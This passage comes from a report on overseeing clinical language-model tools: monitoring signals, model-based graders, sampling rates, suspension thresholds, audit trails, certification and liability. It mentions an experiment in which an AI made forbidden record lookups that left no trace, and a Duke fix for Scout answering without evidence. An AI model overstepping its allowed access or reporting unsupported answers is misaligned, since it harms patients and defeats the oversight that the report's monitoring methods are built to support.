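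Besides the chat window, ChatEHR runs seven automations, which are fixed tasks such as finding inpatients who might be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed got a referral. There may be good reasons for this gap, such as a family's wishes, but a hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

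The right target also depends on the tool. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery is designed to flag more patients than have infections, so its target is for reviewers to confirm an infection in about 10% of flagged patients. A 10% confirmation rate for the hospice tool would be a reason to switch it off.

For the drafting assistant, a hospital might monitor these signals:

| Signal | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
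|---|---|---|
| Errors in a sample of drafts | Drafts have got worse since an update | A small sample misses rare errors |
| Edits and rejected drafts | Subjects on which the drafts are poor | Fewer edits can mean better drafts or less careful nurses |
| Messages sent to the urgent queue | A sudden fall may mean that the assistant is missing emergencies | Illness rises and falls with the season |
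| Complaints from patients and staff | Delays and harm that nobody thought to measure | A patient who gets wrong advice may never find out |
| Drafts on forbidden subjects | Questions about medicines are getting past the routing rule | Software that fails to recognise these questions will also fail to count them |
| Results for different patient groups | Worse drafts for older patients, for example | A small group supplies few cases |

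*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one group of patients. If a group sends 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 drafts will include about five for that group, which is too few to judge how well the system works for them. The hospital would have to read extra drafts for that group.

User ratings are easy to collect, but few people give them. Roughly 5% of ChatEHR's users did. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a similar assistant at an academic medical centre and found ratings for 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Resident doctors used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more. A hospital that relied on ratings would therefore learn little about the residents' problems.

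Shah and colleagues also suggest monitoring whether users still check the outputs, for example by counting how often they open the source documents. If nurses looked up the appointment behind 60% of drafts in January and 15% in June, their review would have weakened even if the drafts were as good as before.

### Rerunning the same tests

The quickest way to check a new version of a model is to run it on cases the hospital has already graded. For each new automation, Stanford keeps a set of patient records, the instructions, and the answers that clinicians agreed on. It reruns the set whenever a provider updates or retires the model, and adds new cases from clinicians' feedback. It also extracts some of the same patients' records again from time to time, which can expose a fault in the data feed. A test with saved records would not have revealed the missing pathology results at Saint-Luc.

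Duke tests for faults it has already fixed. In May 2026 its team found that Scout's search of the record could fail partway through a task. Scout checked only once that it had supporting evidence, so it could in principle have written an answer with none. The team moved the check to just before the final answer, and two tests now run before every release to confirm that Scout cannot answer without evidence.

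A hospital should compare the results case by case. Suppose the drafting assistant's old model failed 15 of 300 test messages and the new one fails 12, but four of those 12 are messages the old model handled correctly, and in all four the patient mentioned bleeding. The hospital should then keep the old model, even though it fails more often overall. It should also run each case several times, since answers can vary between runs, as they did in Xiao's study.

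Fixed tests can't cover uses that nobody predicted. This matters less for automations, which do the same job each time and account for 60% of ChatEHR's usage, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. In the chat window, users can ask anything, and Stanford sorted their questions into 849 kinds of medical task. A person or a program has to read the chat answers to monitor them.

### Grading by a second model

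Stanford uses a second model to check a tenth of ChatEHR's conversations for unsupported claims in summaries. Software cuts each summary into short pieces and finds up to 200 passages in the patient's record that most resemble each piece. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether those passages support the piece.

Across 719 summaries from the first three months, the grader found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at least two. The pilot average was 2.49.

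These figures don't measure how dangerous the summaries were, because naming the wrong author of a note counts as much as giving the wrong potassium level. The grader may also reject a true claim if the software fails to find the right passage. Like an output filter, the grader can't detect omissions.

There is little evidence that automated graders agree with clinicians. When two Stanford clinicians checked how a model had labelled 100 user questions, they agreed on average with 73.5% of its labels for the medical task and 69.5% for the language task (such as summarising or answering a question). Finding a clinical error is probably harder than labelling a question. In Feier's red-teaming study, clinicians checked safety grades and found some of GPT-5's too generous.

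Unell and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict which answers clinicians would reject. They gave it the question, the user's profession and department, and the model in use, but not the answer itself. Its predictions were right about 55% of the time, while assuming that clinicians accepted every answer would have been right 61% of the time. Withholding the answer made this a harsh test, and newer models would probably do better. The result still suggests that a hospital shouldn't substitute one model's judgment for its clinicians' without checking it first.

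A hospital could check a grader by having it and clinicians assess the same few hundred outputs, including some with planted severe errors. The hospital should then count the severe errors the grader misses. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if 98% of outputs are fine, a grader that approves everything will agree with clinicians 98% of the time. Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to validate a grader separately for each quality it judges, and to keep checking it afterwards. Duke uses a second model only as a first screen, and a person confirms each problem before the team reports it as fact.

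### How many outputs does someone have to read?

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 record summaries a month, and one in 1,000 contains a severe error, such as the wrong dose of a blood thinner, for a total of ten severe errors a month. If clinicians read a random 1% of the summaries, or 100 a month, they will find a severe error about once every ten months. They have a 30% chance of finding none in a year, during which about 120 occur. If an update doubled the error rate, they would find one about every five months, which is too few to tell that the rate had changed.

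The hospital can do much better by choosing which summaries to read. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 concern patients on high-risk medicines such as blood thinners and insulin, and seven of the ten severe errors are in those 800:

| What clinicians read each month | Number of summaries | Severe errors among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 1 |
| A random 100 of the 800 high-risk summaries | 100 | 0.9 |
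| All the high-risk summaries | 800 | 7 |
| Everything flagged by a second model that catches eight of the ten errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other summaries | About 208 | 8 |

Reading 100 high-risk summaries takes about as much work as reading 100 random ones and reveals almost nine times as many severe errors. These figures are calculated as if clinicians recognise every error they read. If they missed two-thirds, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, the 0.9 would fall to 0.3.

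Targeting has two drawbacks. Clinicians would never see the other three errors, which may be of a kind that nobody expected. The hospital also could not use the result as its overall error rate, because errors are almost nine times as common in the high-risk group. It could address both problems by choosing part of the sample at random, perhaps 20 of the 100. The last row of the table depends on how good the second model is. If that model caught only three errors instead of eight, clinicians would do nearly as much reading and might conclude that the tool had become safer.

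Unell and colleagues offer another way to choose. They trained a simple statistical model on past ratings to predict, before the assistant answers, whether the user will reject the answer. Its AUC was 0.62 when it used only the question, and 0.72 when it also used who was asking and which language model would answer. That is good enough to find uses that frustrate staff, but it is less useful for safety, since a clinician may reject a correct answer because of its format and accept a wrong one that sounds plausible.

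*Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians check AI-written visit notes by sampling one in 20 and writing a brief version of their own before they read the AI's. Writing first helps them notice what the AI left out, such as the patient's circumstances at home. The paper also recommends checking the notes from certain visits, such as those where a patient learns of a serious diagnosis. Sampling is suited to finding common omissions but not rare, severe errors, because a doctor who writes 4,000 notes a year would compare 200 of them and, at one severe error per 1,000 notes, find one about every five years.

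### Monitoring one skill across several tools

A hospital with a dozen AI tools may not have enough staff to sample each one's output properly. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, where the hospital groups tools by shared skill, such as summarising or translating, and reviews their results together. Tools that use the same model for the same skill are likely to fail in the same way.

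In one example, a hospital uses three summarisation tools, one for hospital stays, one for visit notes, and one for patients' discharge instructions. Each occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to cause concern. When the hospital combines the reports of these omissions, it finds that they happen when the input is very long, and it fixes all three tools by shortening the input first.

An invented example shows why it helps to combine counts across tools. Suppose a hospital reads 100 outputs from each of three tools every month and normally finds two omissions per tool. One month it finds five, four and five. Any one tool could reach five by chance about one month in 19, so a single tool's count would cause little concern. But the total is 14 instead of the usual six, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 20 years.

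Combining results can also hide a problem. If one tool rises to five omissions and the others stay at two, the total is nine, and a total that high occurs by chance about one month in seven. So the hospital has to look at each tool's results as well as the total. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They propose the method without testing it, and their list of skills and measures is unfinished. Still, a hospital that already samples its tools could try it with little more work than using the same error categories for each.

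### When to stop a system

Monitoring protects patients only if the hospital acts on bad results. The oversight committee should set the thresholds for action before launch, because if it first discusses them after something has gone wrong, it will be tempted to wait for another month of data.

A lower threshold for suspending a system catches more real problems but also stops good systems more often by chance. Suppose nurses check 200 of the drafting assistant's drafts each month and find four with a significant fault on average. If the hospital suspended the assistant whenever they found six or more, it would do so by chance about every five months. With a threshold of nine, that would happen about once in four years. But if the fault rate doubled, nurses would find nine or more faulty drafts in only about 40% of months, compared with about 80% for six or more. The hospital could investigate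 at six and suspend at nine. Kellogg and colleagues leave thresholds to future work, but they expect statistical quality control, which factories use to monitor production, to help set them.

Some events should stop the assistant at once, without any counting. An invented set of rules might be:

| What happens | Immediate response | What has to happen before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A drafted reply that changes a dose reaches a patient | The nurse in charge phones the patient and switches off all drafting | A case review; a pharmacist approves the correction |
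| The model or its instructions change without notice | Drafting switches off automatically | The new version passes the fixed tests |
| Nine or more faulty drafts in the monthly sample | The lead nurse suspends drafting | The AI team finds the cause, and a new sample is back to normal |
| Six to eight faulty drafts | Drafting continues, and the AI team investigates within a week | Nothing further, unless the team finds a serious fault |
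| Most of the faults concern one clinic or patient group | The lead nurse removes that group from the scope | Good results on extra drafts for that group |
| No pharmacist is on call | The website shows the phone number instead of the message form | A pharmacist is back on call |

The measures in the last two rows restrict the service without ending it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. Those conditions can include staffing, so a hospital may have to restrict a system even when it is working properly.

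Any nurse on the shift should be able to switch the drafting assistant off, but only its owner should be able to switch it back on. A delay in switching it off could injure someone, which is worse than the extra typing nurses would do after an unnecessary stop. This reasoning does not apply to every tool. If a hospital switched off the tool that screens for surgical infections and nobody took over the work, patients could be harmed.

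Returning to an earlier version is often better than shutting the system down. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each model update as a controlled change, with tests chosen in advance, a recorded approval and a way to go back. A hospital can restore its own earlier instructions in minutes, but can restore the provider's earlier model only if the provider still offers it. Bonn and Saint-Luc run open models on their own servers, so they can keep a copy of the earlier model. Stanford built ChatEHR to work with models from several companies, so the hospital could switch to another model, which would also have to pass the tests.

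Staff also have to do the work while the system is off. One of Stanford's automations screens patients for transfer to a unit for less serious cases. Without it, case managers would again have to read about 120 charts a day, which took roughly four hours. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may also lose the skill to do a task, which makes it hard to take a failing tool offline. They want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI. For example, the nurses who answer messages could write their own replies one evening a month. If they could not keep up, the hospital would know that it could no longer safely switch the assistant off.

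### Reviewing a single failure

Error counts can show that something is wrong without showing why. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a death or complication together, without blame, to find out what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences for failures that involve AI, including near-misses.

A clinician who notices a problem reports which tool was involved, what it produced, what a safe output would have been and what staff did next. Investigators save the input, the output, the model version and any logs, because they may not be able to reproduce the output later. A group that includes clinicians, IT specialists and patient safety staff then reviews the case, and someone takes responsibility for completing each correction by a set date.

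One of their cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. The review classifies the failure in four parts:

| Part | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | The patient's medication history arrived incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggested daily use |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The AI tool relied on the bottle and did not recognise the danger of daily dosing |
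| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | The tool made a refill recommendation that could have caused severe harm if the clinician had accepted it |
| Corrective action | A fixed software check on how often the patient takes methotrexate; a step to verify the medication history; a warning when outside records are incomplete; a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills; monitoring of similar refills |

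A hospital that blamed only the model might have asked the vendor for a better one, or ordered more training if it blamed the clinician. Neither step would have repaired the incomplete history, which could mislead the next model or doctor just as easily.

Mui and colleagues invented the methotrexate case and four others to demonstrate the method. Two reviewers classified all five and agreed on every part, but they appear to be two of the paper's authors, so other reviewers might agree less. Nobody has shown that these reviews prevent later errors. They are still worth trying because many hospitals already hold such conferences and could add AI cases without setting up a new committee. The missed blood thinner would qualify for review even if the assistant's draft had no errors, because the review covers the whole workflow, including a message that nobody opened all weekend.

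### How much monitoring takes place?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article from November, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil does not identify the review, so readers can't check which systems it covered or what it counted as formal oversight. The article's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" also goes further than its evidence, because a hospital may have had oversight that a study didn't mention. Until someone identifies the review, the figure of zero out of 12 is a weak basis for any claim about hospitals in general.

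Better-documented sources also suggest that monitoring is uncommon, though they mostly concern older kinds of AI. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey that found about a quarter of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic re-evaluation, and that hospitals are rarely funded or required to do one. Hospitals that want to monitor their tools also have little research to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found the evidence on specific methods sparse and inconsistent.

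Stanford and Duke show that a hospital can monitor a language model in routine use. Both are wealthy academic centres that built their own tools, so they control the logs and employ people who can analyse them. A hospital that buys a finished product may have to ask the vendor for the same data, and its contract should include access to that data.

Even these two have gaps. Duke did not compile a complete record of incidents during Scout's expansion because it prioritized getting the system running. Stanford has no accuracy figures for some of its automations, including the transfer tool, because it launched them before it had a consistent way to collect clinicians' feedback.

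## How are the controls audited, and who answers when they fail?

The team that runs a system does most of the monitoring, and it may be wrong about how well its own rules work. An audit is a check by someone outside that team. The term can mean testing the model, checking that a control exists on paper, or testing whether the control works in use, and a hospital can pass any one of these and fail the others.

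Suppose the rule for the drafting assistant is that severe symptoms are escalated within an hour. An auditor would ask for different evidence in each case:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor asks for | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Past and invented messages about severe symptoms, with clinicians' grades; the share that the assistant marks as urgent; the same results for every version since launch | Whether anyone opens the urgent queue |
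| Checking the control on paper | The written rule and its definition of "severe"; the owner's name; staff rotas and training records; the committee's approval | Whether staff follow the rule on a Saturday night |
| Testing the control in use | The time each patient sent a message and the time a clinician acted on it; severe messages that the assistant missed; the response to an unannounced test message | Whether an hour is soon enough |

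The last kind of audit takes the most work, partly because the obvious records can be misleading. Suppose the urgent queue received 40 messages last quarter and nurses dealt with 38 of them within an hour. The hospital would report 95% compliance. An auditor who also reads the routine messages finds ten more that describe severe symptoms, none of which a nurse reached in time, so the true figure is 38 out of 50, or 76%. The queue's log doesn't include those ten because it contains only the messages that the assistant recognised as urgent.

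The auditor also has to decide when the hour starts and ends. If it ends when a nurse opens the message, the nurse can meet the target without phoning the patient.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and playbooks

The Joint Commission, a non-profit that sets standards for US hospitals and inspects them, has begun to audit how hospitals govern AI. It is working with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025, CHAI announced that the two would publish general guidance, then detailed playbooks, and finally offer a voluntary certification (CHAI, 2025).

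Joint Commission and CHAI's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

1. **Policies and governance.** The hospital has a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and keeps its board informed.
2. **Privacy and transparency.** It tells patients when AI directly affects their care and asks for consent where relevant.
3. **Data security.** It encrypts patient data, restricts access and limits what vendors may do with the data.
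4. **Quality monitoring.** It asks vendors how they tested a tool, then keeps checking the tool, more often if it informs clinical decisions.
5. **Voluntary, blinded reporting.** It reports safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons without naming the hospital.
6. **Risk and bias assessment.** It finds out whether the tool suits the patients it serves, before launch and afterwards.
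7. **Education and training.** It teaches staff how to use each tool and where the tool's limits are.

The escalation rule relates to at least three of these elements, but none of them sets a deadline, a maximum error rate or a sample size. The guidance recommends that hospitals reserve a contractual right to audit vendors, but only for compliance with the data use agreement. A hospital that copied the clause could check whether a vendor had misused its patients' data, but it might have no right to see how the vendor tested the latest model.

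The law firm Katten notes in *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* that the guidance is not binding but could become a model for later accreditation requirements. Such requirements would matter much more to hospitals than a voluntary scheme.

Blinded reporting can reveal problems that no hospital could find alone. If an update makes a drafting tool miss urgent messages, each customer may see one odd failure, while an organisation that receives reports from 20 customers sees a pattern. The patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Voluntary reports cannot show how common an error is, though, because nobody knows how many hospitals saw the same failure and did not report it.

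CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May, after workshops with more than 150 people who lead AI work in health care. They cover policy, organisational structure, resources, the AI lifecycle, risk assessment, data management, outside vendors, and training. They are more practical than the guidance. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community clinics, lists templates for incident reporting, criteria for retiring a tool, and clauses that let a hospital audit a vendor or end its contract.

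CHAI's risk-rating tool, which the slides also describe, gives a system the lowest risk rating for human oversight if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. The inbox in Biro's experiment would have earned that rating because the doctors reviewed every draft, even though they missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. A hospital that uses the tool should base this rating on how many errors its reviewers catch.

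### What the certification covers

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on 1 June 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas of standards: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The fee depends on the applicant's type and size. Applicants do not need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

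The certificate applies to an organisation. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) stresses that the programme does not evaluate or certify individual AI products or appropriate uses for them. A certified hospital could therefore be using a drafting assistant that gives bad dosing advice. Vendors cannot treat a customer's certificate as proof that their products are safe, and patients should not read it as approval of the chatbot on the hospital's website.

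Surveyors look at documents such as the hospital's written list of permitted and prohibited uses, its plans for dealing with bias, and its training, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). They also use "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. The surveyor picks one AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asks for everything connected with it.

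Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, described his organisation's tracer in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The surveyor chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the organisation's largest corporate partners, then asked for the data behind the hospital's evaluation, how it introduced the tool and how it rated the risk. Next, the surveyor asked staff whether they followed the tool unquestioningly, found it useful or knew it existed. One emergency nurse said she treats the AI's output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

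Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. No other health system appears to have announced earning it by early December. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Healthcare Dive that many of the coalition's health systems were preparing to apply.

Other organisations have started rival schemes. URAC, a US accreditation body, gave its first health care AI accreditations to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology will pilot a programme for radiology facilities at ten sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A scheme limited to one specialty could require more specific evidence, because radiology departments use similar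 tools for similar tasks.

### Does certification reward paperwork?

A hospital that writes good policies may do well in an inspection whether or not its staff follow them. *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* (Divakaran, 2026) lists a "risk of formalistic compliance" as the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that organisations can be certified against. The same worry applies here. Hackensack Meridian has 18 hospitals and hundreds of other sites, and its certification took three weeks. The applicant pays the certifier, and none of the five areas requires a hospital to achieve a particular result.

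Defenders can reply that the three weeks came after Hackensack Meridian had used its own governance framework for four years. A hospital also has to write down a one-hour rule before it can test it. Olsen (2026) writes in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission wants the scheme to suit everyone from large health systems to small rural clinics. If the scheme required a data science team, or several hundred graded outputs a month, most small clinics could not apply.

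The tracer is the best answer to the critics, because talking to the people who use a tool can expose a policy that exists only on paper. But an interview reveals what a nurse thinks she does, which may differ from what she does. The nurse who compares AI output to a blood count has a sensible attitude, but the doctors in Biro's experiment might have described theirs similarly.

The Joint Commission could fix much of this without setting national thresholds. It could require hospitals to produce one measured result from live use for each tool that a surveyor traces, such as last quarter's escalation times or the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. A small clinic could do this with 20 messages. Until the scheme requires something similar, the certificate is weak evidence that a hospital's people and procedures catch errors, though it is decent evidence that they are in place.

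### Three lines of oversight

Inspectors visit rarely, so the hospital has to audit itself in between. A common way to divide the work, in business as well as in health care, has three lines:

- **The team that runs the system.** The lead nurse looks at the urgent queue every day and finds cover when someone is ill.
- **Risk and safety staff.** Patient safety, privacy and quality specialists help to write the one-hour rule, review the monthly figures and challenge the lead nurse's explanations.
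- **Internal audit.** Auditors who had no part in choosing or running the assistant test whether the others are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Divakaran adapts this model to hospitals and gives executives and clinical leaders the first line, because they decide why the hospital uses AI and under what conditions. The paper places the second line in the hospital's existing patient safety and quality systems. If a separate AI office handles everything, safety staff may never hear about the failures. The argument is sensible, but Divakaran based it on regulations, standards and published cases and did not test it in a hospital.

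The AI committee should not be the only body that audits the assistant, because it approved the assistant and has a reason to believe that the approval was right. Internal auditors are independent, but they usually know more about finance than about drugs such as blood thinners, so they may need help from a pharmacist in a department that doesn't use the assistant.

A small clinic has no internal auditors, but two clinics could check each other's message queues once a year, provided they settle the privacy agreements first. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends a structure that small hospitals can use too. It makes clear who has control, how staff report harm and how they escalate problems.

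### What an audit trail has to hold

An auditor who wants to know what happened to one patient depends on records that the hospital decided to keep long before anything went wrong. For the patient who forgot her blood thinner, these would be enough to reconstruct the case:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the patient ask, and when? | Her original message and the time she sent it |
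| What information did the model have? | A copy of everything the software passed to the model, as it stood at that moment |
| Which system produced the draft? | The model version, standing instructions and filter settings |
| What did it produce? | Every draft and urgency label, including text that a filter blocked |
| What else did it do? | The access log for the assistant's account |
| Who checked the draft, and how? | When the nurse opened it, whether she looked at the prescription, what she changed and when she approved it |
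| What did the patient receive? | The final message, its delivery time and a note of any phone call |
| What happened next? | A link to any later complaint, incident report or hospital admission |

Many hospitals would keep the final message because it belongs to the patient's record, but the message alone could hide the failure. If the assistant drafted a careful reply at 6 p.m. on Friday and a nurse sent it at 8 a.m. on Monday, an investigator would find nothing wrong with the text and would need the times to see that the patient waited 62 hours.

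The hospital has to save the output when the model produces it, because neither a rerun nor the model's own explanation can reliably replace it. The hospital also has to save the access log, because many of the forbidden lookups in Lee's experiment left no trace in the output text.

The people who run the system should not be able to alter its logs. Duke had to make Scout's logs verifiable before the wider launch. If the vendor stores the logs, the hospital needs a contract that lets it retrieve them quickly, even after it stops paying for the product.

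Deciding how long to keep everything is harder. Bonn's 30-day limit on chats protects privacy, but the EU's AI Act will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems, and patients in many US states have two years or more to sue over an injury. A reasonable compromise is to keep whatever influenced a patient's care for as long as the medical record, and to delete everything else early.

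### How many hospitals test their tools?

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of getting worse. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

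The federal government's health IT office reported higher figures for 2024, with about four in five of the hospitals that used predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and about three in four for bias. Hospitals were describing their own practice, and one could answer "yes" after testing a single model once, so these surveys are closer to a check on paper than to a test in use. They also concern predictive models, whose accuracy a hospital can calculate by comparing predictions with what happened to patients, whereas someone has to read a language model's drafts to check them.

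England's two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, are mandatory. Researchers used freedom of information requests to ask NHS organisations which of their digital tools met them. Of nearly 15,000 tools in use, only about a quarter were fully assured under both standards. The count includes all kinds of health software, and a tool without a safety case may still be safe. But if most tools were not fully assured even when the law required it, most AI tools are unlikely to be assured through a voluntary certificate.

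Staff may also not know the rules, such as the one-hour rule, and so fail to follow them. Healthcare Dive cites a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer in which just 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

### Malpractice claims

In the United States, a patient who is injured by poor care usually sues for malpractice. She has to show that a clinician had a duty to care for her, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and injured her as a result. A model has no licence and no money, so she has to bring the claim against a person or an organisation.

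The clinician is the most obvious person to hold responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions. A hospital answers for its employees' negligence and can also be negligent itself, for example if it provides too few staff.

A claim against the provider is harder. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, so the rules on defective products are difficult to apply. The provider can also argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. The FDA's exemption of decision support from device law may help that argument in court, because it applies only to software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so nobody can be sure how they will treat language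 models.

Small differences in the facts could change who answers for the missed dose. If the nurse had plenty of time, could see the prescription and still approved a double dose, her mistake would be central, and the hospital would probably pay as her employer. If she had 30 seconds and no access to the prescription, the patient's lawyer would focus on the hospital's decision to set up the job that way. If nobody opened the message all weekend, the fault may be the hospital's alone, because it ran the inbox without staffing it.

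Audit results can become evidence too. A hospital that planted 50 errors, learned that its nurses missed 20 and changed nothing would look worse in court than one that never ran the test, which discourages hospitals from testing. US law has partly addressed this since 2005 by strongly protecting safety analyses that hospitals send to listed Patient Safety Organizations from use in lawsuits. Patients can still get their ordinary medical records, which the protection does not cover. They may never see the hospital's own analysis of what went wrong, which is a real drawback, but without the protection the hospital might not have written one.

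### What contracts can shift

A contract between the hospital and the provider mainly decides which of them bears the cost of a patient's claim. The patient can still sue the hospital. Suppose a provider changes its model without the notice it promised, and the new version labels an urgent message as routine. The hospital pays the patient $2 million and then claims the money from the provider. If the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital must cover the other $1.9 million.

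The hospital should therefore read the liability cap as carefully as the promise of notice. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language, vendor questions and a matrix for assigning responsibilities. Such a matrix typically lists who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom they must consult or inform. For the one-hour rule, it would show whether the vendor or the hospital has to notice when the urgent queue stops working.

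Large hospital groups can negotiate these terms. CHAI's slides say that community health centres have limited power to do so, and suggest sharing services with similar organisations. Clinics that buy together might obtain a higher cap or the right to see test results, which a clinic buying alone would probably not get.

### Cases against a provider and a hospital

Regulators can act before anyone proves that a patient was harmed. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records and drafted notes at four or more large Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

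Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The attorney general relied on consumer protection law, which applies to misleading claims whether or not the product is a medical device.

A hospital could have questioned the figure. To be 95% confident that its severe error rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 graded outputs with no severe errors. It would also have to define "severe" and say who graded the outputs. A buyer who asks for those details may learn more from the vendor's reaction than from the number.

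In November 2025, a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, over its use of the ambient documentation software Abridge. He alleged that Sharp had recorded his appointment without his consent, and that his medical note said he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

These are allegations, but they point to a serious weakness in audits that rely on documents. If software adds a sentence about consent to every note, an auditor who checks the notes will find perfect compliance even if no doctor ever asks. The auditor would have to listen to some of the recordings, or phone patients and ask what they remember.

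The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change the position of providers in Europe. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the provider was careless. A court can order a provider to disclose relevant evidence, and if the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider can show otherwise. A provider that deletes its logs too early may lack the evidence to defend itself.

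## When may a system act without a clinician's prior approval?

The drafting assistant cannot send a reply until a nurse approves it, which protects patients but makes them wait. Utah is testing whether it can relax a similar rule in stages. Its pilots mostly involve renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written, which is easier than answering questions about missed doses. The state publishes its agreements with the companies, so anyone can check the limits.

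### Utah's power to waive its own rules

State law determines who may prescribe, and it does not authorize software to do so. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company, partly to find out whether the rule should change. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can extend it or end it at any time for any reason. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

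Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed the first agreement on prescriptions in October 2025 and began taking requests in January 2026. The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its title. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews a prescription.

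The Division also promises not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. This promise is hard to reconcile with the Office's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians "are untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but the state has given up one of its usual ways of holding that doctor to account.

### What Doctronic's system may do

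A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves who they are through an outside identity service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the names and checks Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician with a Utah licence.
3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any tests the patient should have had.
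4. The AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew anything outside a list of about 190 drugs. The list excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids, but it includes two common blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. The patient who forgot her tablet could therefore use such a system to renew her prescription, but the agreement would not cover telling her whether to take two tonight.

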